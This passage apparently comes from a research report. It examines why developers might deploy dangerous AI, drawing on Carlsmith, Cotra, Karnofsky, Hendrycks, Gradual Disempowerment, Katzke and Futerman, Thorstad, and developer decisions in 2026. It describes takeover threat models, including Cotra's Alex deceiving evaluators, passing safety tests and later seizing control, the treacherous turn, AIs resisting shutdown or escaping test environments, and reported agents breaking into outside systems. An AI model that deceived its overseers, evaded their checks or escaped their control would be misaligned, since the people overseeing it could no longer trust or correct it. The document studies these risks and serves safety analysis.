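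In the book, they compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung but the last multiplies a climber's money by five. Reaching the last rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung it is. A climber who thought only about money, and counted death as losing it all, would take the next step at any risk below 80%, because at 80% the remaining 20% chance of five times as much money is worth the same as standing still.

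Hardly anyone values their life so little, so the money alone does not explain why the climbers continue. Like the competitors in Vinge's argument, they must also doubt the danger or expect somebody else to reach the last rung anyway. The ladder does explain why experience protects them so little, since every climber below the top has only seen steps that paid.

MIRI also argues that people will pay for AI that can finish long, complicated projects, and that such an AI has to persist when something gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes, but keeps playing to win. An AI that pursues a goal in the world with the same persistence, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, has a reason to resist being switched off.

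Garfinkel had also reasoned from what customers want, but reached the opposite conclusion. He expected companies to solve alignment problems while developing a useful product, because nobody will pay for a robot that rips open the sofa. In MIRI's account, the quality that makes the product worth buying also makes it dangerous. Both accounts can be true of the same AI. It might behave well in every way its owner can check, yet be persistent in a way that becomes harmful only once it is powerful. But then a company could sell many such systems at a profit before any of them was a threat, and the people in MIRI's account would already have years of experience with commercial AI.

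### Influence before release

Carlsmith accepts that a system could gain power without anyone releasing it, but he regards deliberate deployment as the main risk. He would prefer misbehaviour to occur during development, because developers have more control over a system then and can deliberately try to provoke misbehaviour. A laboratory that noticed its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could easily shut it down, but an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove.

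Internal deployment, in which a company uses an AI system for its own work, falls between escape and release. In April 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a primer on it, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues). A company may use its most capable system for AI research long before it sells that system, if it ever does. The primer describes two dangers. A misaligned system that does much of a company's research could gain resources and shape its successors without anyone noticing. A company could also use an obedient system to build up enormous power out of public view.

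Under Carlsmith's definition, a system in this position is already deployed, so the primer does not contradict him. But it does make "deployed or not" a poor question. A model that writes code for its maker, chooses which experiments to run and helps train the next model may influence the world more than a chatbot with millions of users. The staff who gave it each of these tasks may never have thought they were releasing anything.

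Internal use also weakens the reasons for caution that critics relied on. The system has no customers who could return it, and a regulator that examines products before they go on sale may never see it. The company still has to consider its own safety, but it benefits early from faster research, which is worth most when rivals are close behind.

An AI might also reach outside systems while its makers are still testing it, if the test environment has a flaw they have not noticed. It would then have influence although nobody had released it, and its makers might not know at first.

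Such an escape would not by itself mean that people had permanently lost control. If the makers found out within days and the AI had only copied some data, they could shut it down and repair the flaw. The escape would matter far more if the AI had spent those days securing money and computers that its makers could not take away.

### What a system under test could keep

For building the system to be enough, the system would have to take power and keep it. Carlsmith lists some of the requirements, including money, secrecy, a great deal of computing capacity, and either automated equipment or people willing to work for the system. The AI would also have to defeat the security measures of its time, which other AI systems might help run. An AI better than any human expert could still lose to a well-equipped organisation.

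Whether it would lose depends on how AI capabilities grow. Carlsmith separates several ideas that people often conflate when they discuss a sudden takeoff. Fast progress need not depart from earlier trends or put one group far ahead. The reply that building is enough depends most on how large a lead one group has. If ten laboratories reached a dangerous level in the same month, an AI that escaped from one of them would face the systems the other nine had built. Those systems might help stop it, unless they were also misaligned and joined it.

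Soares expected a large lead because he thought the results of thinking improve abruptly as its quality rises. He wrote that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. An AI project might therefore spend years raising its systems from one low level to the next, then pass the dangerous level in a weekend. He also expected few warning shots, because such abrupt improvement would leave hardly any systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone.

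Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly persuasive, but doubted that it applied to technology in general. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and engineers took years to build one that could cross the Atlantic. He thought an AI that could almost design advanced nanotechnology might still do impressive things. Soares agreed, but answered that a mostly complete design would not be enough to save the world.

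Some defenders of MIRI's position deny that it depends on a sudden jump in capability. One of them compares AI to a dragon raised in a city. Its keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and what they learned has to work the first time they face a dragon that strong. This holds whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow. If two dozen things change when it reaches full strength, careful keepers might have seen early signs of 12 and guessed another six, but the other six would still surprise them.

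A critic replied that different conditions may be alike in the respects that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works when its owner takes it to Australia. To show that safety methods will fail on a stronger AI, one has to explain why its strength would make them fail. The critic agreed that the reason is clear in one case, when an AI is already working against its makers and hides this until it can win.

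That case is Bostrom's treacherous turn again, and it is as dangerous in a product as in a laboratory. Gradual progress does change the world around the AI, however. The critic thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if there were about three years between AI systems of roughly human ability and vastly superior ones, because people could study the earlier systems and use them for safety work. The defender doubted that even two thirds of the methods developed in that time would still work on the stronger systems, and thought two thirds would not be enough.

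## 2022 to 2026: racing and release decisions become named assumptions

The argument that a dangerous AI will take over once it is built also needs a forecast of whether anyone will build it. From 2022, several authors named the assumption that someone will, and asked what would follow from it. Ajeya Cotra (2022) made it a condition of her argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, and told readers that she was not defending it.

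### Cotra's conditions

Cotra, who like Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions all hold:

- *Racing forward.* AI companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- *HFDT scales far.* HFDT, or "human feedback on diverse tasks", means training one large model on many kinds of work and rewarding it according to human judgements and other measures. Companies that keep scaling this up eventually get models that can do frontier research on their own.
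- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

She thought the assumption about HFDT was plausible enough to examine. She adopted the other two as a starting point, "not because I believe they are true". In her experience, conversations about AI takeover tended to turn to how people would respond to warning signs, or whether they would build such systems at all. She wanted to work out first what would happen if nobody took special care.

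In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Alex understands that it is being trained. It learns that it earns the most reward by looking safe and helpful, and by deceiving its evaluators when they won't notice. It passes Magma's safety tests. Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet and sets them to work on research. The copies design better chips and software, which let Magma run more copies, until people can no longer follow what they are doing. At that point, Alex can get more reward by seizing control than by pleasing people.

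Magma's release of Alex follows from the assumption of a naive safety effort, though it is not itself one of the three assumptions. The racing forward assumption is about training. Magma's precautions are the ones that make a model fit to sell. They stop it from insulting users or deleting a customer's code, and Alex passes every test of that kind. A company that cared sincerely about safety in general could therefore deploy Alex and think it was acting responsibly. Magma is in what Garfinkel called the unhappy valley, where a model is aligned well enough to sell but not to be safe.

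If Magma catches Alex trying to get round the company's security, the easiest response is to penalise that behaviour. Cotra expected this to make Alex more patient. Magma could shut Alex down instead, but unless Magma was far ahead of its competitors, somebody else would probably deploy a similar, perhaps more dangerous, system.

If the racing forward assumption is false, and companies stop at models too weak to defeat humanity, the takeover Cotra describes doesn't happen. If the naive safety assumption is false, her argument yields no prediction. She claimed only that avoiding a takeover probably takes specific measures, not that it is extremely hard. Her estimate of "more likely than not" therefore applies only if all three of her assumptions hold. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance of that gets a takeover probability of a little over 10% from her argument, and needs a separate estimate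 for the remaining 80% of cases.

Cotra was less neutral about racing than her method required. Her impression was that many safety researchers were counting on AI companies to push ahead until they reached a dangerous zone and then become more careful. She was "substantially less optimistic" because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race and everybody else to feel some pressure to get there first.

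She also expected the evidence to stay ambiguous, because researchers who stop finding bad behaviour may have removed it or only taught the model to recognise their tests. Meanwhile the model might be helping to cure diseases and cut carbon emissions, and its owners might be pulling ahead of other companies or countries. She thought people might need unmistakable evidence to resist deploying such a model, and that they might never get it.

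These reasons for the deployment step resemble Carlsmith's. But Cotra gave them near the end, to support the modest claim that the racing forward assumption "might end up being accurate". Someone can reject them all and still accept her technical argument, which is harder when a text mixes the two.

Cotra treated the laboratory as fully separate from the outside world for simplicity, much as Carlsmith treated deployment as a single moment. But she expected companies to keep training models that were already in use, so a company that wanted to pause might have to withdraw a model its customers relied on.

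### When a careful developer would release

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager at Open Philanthropy, took up the question she had put aside. In 2022 he distinguished the technical problem of alignment from what he called the AI deployment problem, the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. He described an "action risk" that a company might cause a catastrophe by deploying, and an "inaction risk" that by holding back it might allow somebody less careful to deploy. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield where one mine endangers all the runners.

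A calculation with invented numbers shows how inaction risk changes the case for release. Suppose a developer cares only about preventing a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If it waits, it expects a rival's system to cause one with a probability of 20%. If it deploys first and its own system is sound, it can use that system to find security holes and spot dangerous projects, which would cut the danger from rivals to 10%. Let *a* be the probability that its own system causes the catastrophe. Deploying is safer than waiting when

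*a* + (1 − *a*) × 10% < 20%,

which is true whenever *a* is below about 11%. At 8%, deploying gives a total risk of about 17%.

This developer accepts an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe while counting everybody's losses in full. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's chapter, a laboratory that counted the losses to society would have deployed only if the chance was below about 0.1%, because waiting was safe. Critics had asked why anyone would release a dangerous AI. In Karnofsky's problem, a developer might do so because waiting is also dangerous, without being greedy or mistaken about the tests.

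The case for deploying assumes that a rival is about to deploy something dangerous and that the developer's own release would help restrain rivals. If no rival is about to do so, there is no inaction risk and the developer should wait. It should also wait if its release would do nothing to restrain rivals, because it would then add a new danger without reducing the existing one. Someone who argues that "we have to deploy, because others will" has usually supported only the first assumption.

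The calculation is also very sensitive to errors in *a*. If the developer believes *a* is 8% but it is really 15%, deploying raises the total risk to 23.5%, which is worse than waiting. Karnofsky noted how easily a company could conclude that its own systems were safer than other people's. If several companies each think they are the careful one, each can justify a release by pointing to the others.

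Karnofsky advised careful companies to deploy only when a catastrophe was unlikely, and to look for other ways to reduce the risk from rivals. They might merge or make deals with competitors, protect their models from theft, and demonstrate the dangers to others. Governments might monitor AI projects around the world and shut down the reckless ones. He expected ordinary commercial incentives to produce little of this, and pointed out that shareholders might sue a normal company for holding back a profitable system. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, he thought the situation would be nerve-wracking, because so many groups might try to build one without the extra effort.

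### Competition as a separate source of risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational failures and rogue AIs. It defines the race as "Competitive pressures that could drive us to deploy AIs in unsafe ways", although this is in nobody's best interest. Unlike Cotra's assumption, this definition concerns deployment directly.

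It also covers harm from AI systems that follow instructions. Armies might give AI control of weapons and cyberattacks, so that an accident could turn into a war before people could intervene. Companies might automate their workers' jobs until society depended on AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition between AI systems to favour selfish ones over the longer term, much as natural selection would.

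The remedy depends on the claim that nobody benefits from racing. If all the competitors would be better off at a safer pace, each has a reason to accept the regulation and international agreements that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. But they also argue that some actors may risk extinction rather than accept defeat. Such an actor sees racing as in its own interest and would have little use for an agreement that left it the loser. Their definition therefore fits rival companies better than enemies at war.

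Without a race, the other three sources remain, and people can still put dangerous systems to use. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes an AI with biological skills, hoping to save lives, which somebody else might then use to make a weapon. The team has no competitor to beat, but the least cautious group still decides for everyone, as in Carlsmith's argument about the number of actors. A company could also leak a model by accident, lose it to thieves, or silence employees who noticed a problem.

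Their categories are meant to help people find remedies and are a poor basis for adding up probabilities. A rogue AI does harm only after it has gained influence, and competition is one of the main reasons people might give it influence. Adding separate estimates of the risk from races and the risk from rogue AIs would therefore count many of the same catastrophes twice.

### Losing control through ordinary purchases

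In all these accounts, somebody eventually deploys a system that no one should have used. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require such a deployment. It can happen even if no AI deceives its makers or plots with other AIs, capabilities don't rise suddenly, and each system does roughly what its buyer wanted.

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people fairly well. People bring this about deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. It also happens because these institutions cannot run without human work, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen them run without it. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy,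 and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, money no longer flows mainly to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions could then gradually stop serving people's interests, until people could no longer influence them or, in the worst case, afford food and land.

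They give several reasons why companies would keep adopting AI. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make faster decisions. Companies can copy an AI as soon as they have the computers to run it, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that do not apply to machines. And once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, so employers will need AI even more.

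Suppose employers hand 7% of the remaining human work to AI every year. People would still do about 48% of the work after ten years, but only about 11% after 30. In any one year, a manager would have decided whether to hand over a few tasks, and might have been right about all of them.

The critics' question is less of a problem here, because nobody releases an AI that is dangerous by itself. Lines 2 and 3 of the five-line chain near the start of this report no longer have to mention misaligned systems. But at the end of the chain, Kulveit and colleagues now have to show that many sensible purchases would together cause a permanent loss of control, and that people would let this happen.

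Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would find it hard to use one institution to protect another. For example, voters might try to use the state to preserve human jobs. But the companies that profit from AI would have growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion, and each success would make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a version in which people do not become poorer. They live on investments or a basic income while the economy grows quickly, and that growth hides how little of the economy they still direct.

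This explains why people might act late better than it explains why they could not act early. At first, people still have votes and most of the money, and they could tax AI profits or require human approval for important decisions before the companies grew too strong. The influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe can run in either direction, and their argument holds only if it runs mostly from companies to voters. The argument also depends on countries that keep people in charge falling behind those that do not, which Christiano claimed in a single sentence in 2019. If human oversight turned out to be only a small competitive disadvantage, or if people remained necessary for enough kinds of work, societies could use AI widely and still keep control of it.

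Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that adoption would be so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that safety requires people to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases. In criminal justice, the programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend mostly rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

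These cases show that a new method can exist for a long time before people use it in serious decisions. The sepsis tool is an awkward example of caution, however, because hospitals were already using it when outside researchers found that it worked poorly. It resembles the kind of error Carlsmith describes, in which the makers trust a test that differs from real use. People discovered the harm and it could be contained, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But slow adoption by hospitals and courts does not slow internal deployment at an AI company.

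### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Cotra and Karnofsky treat competition as a pressure that careful people would have to resist. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that well-informed governments would have no good reason to race. They were responding to proposals that the United States build artificial superintelligence before China does. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though aimed at artificial general intelligence rather than superintelligence.

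Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind these proposals. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean for them. They do not defend either assumption. They accept both for the sake of argument, and try to show that together they make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

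- *War.* A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. A rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
- *Loss of control.* If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a very rapid rise in capability. That is also when its makers are most likely to lose control of it. And a system that could defeat the armies of great powers could defeat the army of the state that built it.
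- *Concentrated power.* Whoever controlled such a system would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could escape the danger of war, and argue against each. Its rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but that would contradict the assumption that states are well informed. The state might keep the project secret, but a project of this size would be almost impossible to hide. Its rivals might believe they could win the race, but then they must be close behind, so the state's victory is not assured.

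They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. A table with invented payoffs shows the difference. The figures are what one state gets, and the other state's payoffs have the same pattern:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

The state's best outcome is for both to hold back, because racing alone is dangerous even for the winner. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing, so it should hold back when *q* is above one half. Inspections that raised *q* from 40% to 90% would lead it to hold back instead of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than the 3 it gets when both hold back, so the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

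On these assumptions, a race continues only because the states distrust each other. Vinge had expected progress to continue even if every government was in deadly fear of the result, and Katzke and Futerman can explain how that might happen. But they also show that it is not inevitable, because two governments that could check on each other would prefer to stop.

The argument depends heavily on its assumption about survival. A government that wanted to dominate the world, or hated its rival enough, might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also limit their argument to superintelligence. If AI strengthened countries gradually by spreading through their economies, they think the leader would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, and their reasons for restraint would not apply in the same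 way. Companies could then go on competing for customers. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This is doubtful if superintelligence grows out of models that companies already sell, since inspectors would have to decide when an ordinary product had become a forbidden one.

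*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that winning the race safely would not be enough to prevent catastrophe, because AGI brings several independent risks. Even if research aligned the winner's system, as supporters of racing often hope, someone could still use it to dominate the world, and a society that prevented this for some years might fail to later. If, for illustration, misalignment, misuse and war each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 27%, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to 19%.

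In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne treat a collective decision not to build extremely powerful AI as one of four ways humanity might survive, all of which must fail for AI to destroy it. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If neither happens, powerful AI systems might have goals that would not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

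This gives the human decision its own probability. If each way of surviving has a 50% chance of working once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. Someone who thinks a ban is impossible sets that chance to zero and gets 12.5%. Soares's objection to Carlsmith's optimistic version also applies to these 50% figures. But a pessimist who uses the list must at least state how unlikely a ban is, which Yudkowsky's argument about competition did not require.

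### Critics who dispute other steps

Two of the most careful critiques mostly leave these assumptions alone, even though authors had by then named them. Katja Grace, who had pressed Carlsmith on what counts as unintended, published a long list of counterarguments in 2022. The argument she was criticising starts from superhuman AI systems that people have already built. She asked whether such systems would pursue goals, whether those goals would be bad, and whether the systems would be strong enough to ruin the future. Those objections would matter just as much if companies deployed every system they built.

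Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, comes closer. He quotes Carlsmith's premises, including the one about strong incentives. His reconstruction then has a separate line, which he calls Misaligned Deployment, for the claim that people will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. This is nearly the deployment step as this report defines it.

Thorstad objects to the word "misaligned". An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To support a catastrophe, the claim must be about agents so misaligned that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get what they want. Thorstad asks why we should expect people to deploy such agents. He considers three answers: developers reward the wrong thing, goals that worked in training go wrong elsewhere, and bad goals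 are hard to detect. He grants that each problem may occur to some degree, but finds no good argument that any would occur on the scale required.

All three answers explain how a badly misaligned agent might come to exist or escape notice, but none explains why people might deploy one they had doubts about. Thorstad therefore never discusses competition, externalities or rivals. If he is right, he does not need to, because there would be no such agents to deploy. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do, since a deceptive agent would give the same answer.

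An assumption about deployment enters Thorstad's paper at another point. He requires a threat to be "durable", meaning that people cannot easily fix it, because otherwise they could avoid the risk. He applies this requirement to a mathematical argument that AI agents will tend to resist shutdown because being switched off leaves them with no further options. He suggests giving an agent a large set of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that it can enter but never leave. The same mathematics implies that most agents would then choose to go there.

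The example is a fair test of the mathematics. But an easy fix removes a danger only if everyone who builds such agents uses it, and saying that they will is a claim about developers. Karnofsky worried about this case when he imagined a safe system that took only 10% more effort.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its policy on dangerous capabilities. It had earlier pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is direct evidence for the assumption that competition weakens caution, and it comes from a company that had taken the danger seriously enough to make the pledge. It also matches the 2013 race model,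 in which the leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger. But Anthropic might still pause without having promised to, and the change does not show that the company would deploy a system it believed to be misaligned.

OpenAI's conduct in September counts against the step, at least in its simple form. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had also paused training of its latest models that month, which the Associated Press linked to incidents in which its agents had probed US government websites. So a leading company found a warning sign and withheld a product while its rivals were selling theirs, much as Shah and Garfinkel had hoped. The warning was unusually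 hard to ignore, though, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation in July. The episode also does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that passed its tests, and shelving a public release does not rule out using the model internally.

Several leaders also asked for a slower pace. Katzke and Futerman had quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in 2024 as wanting democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. In September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. People in a trust dilemma would call for a slower pace, since each would rather slow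 down if the others did too, but so might people who only want their rivals to slow down. The agreements they are willing to sign are better evidence of their motives than their public statements. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House providing for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives a company that holds back little assurance that its competitors will do the same.
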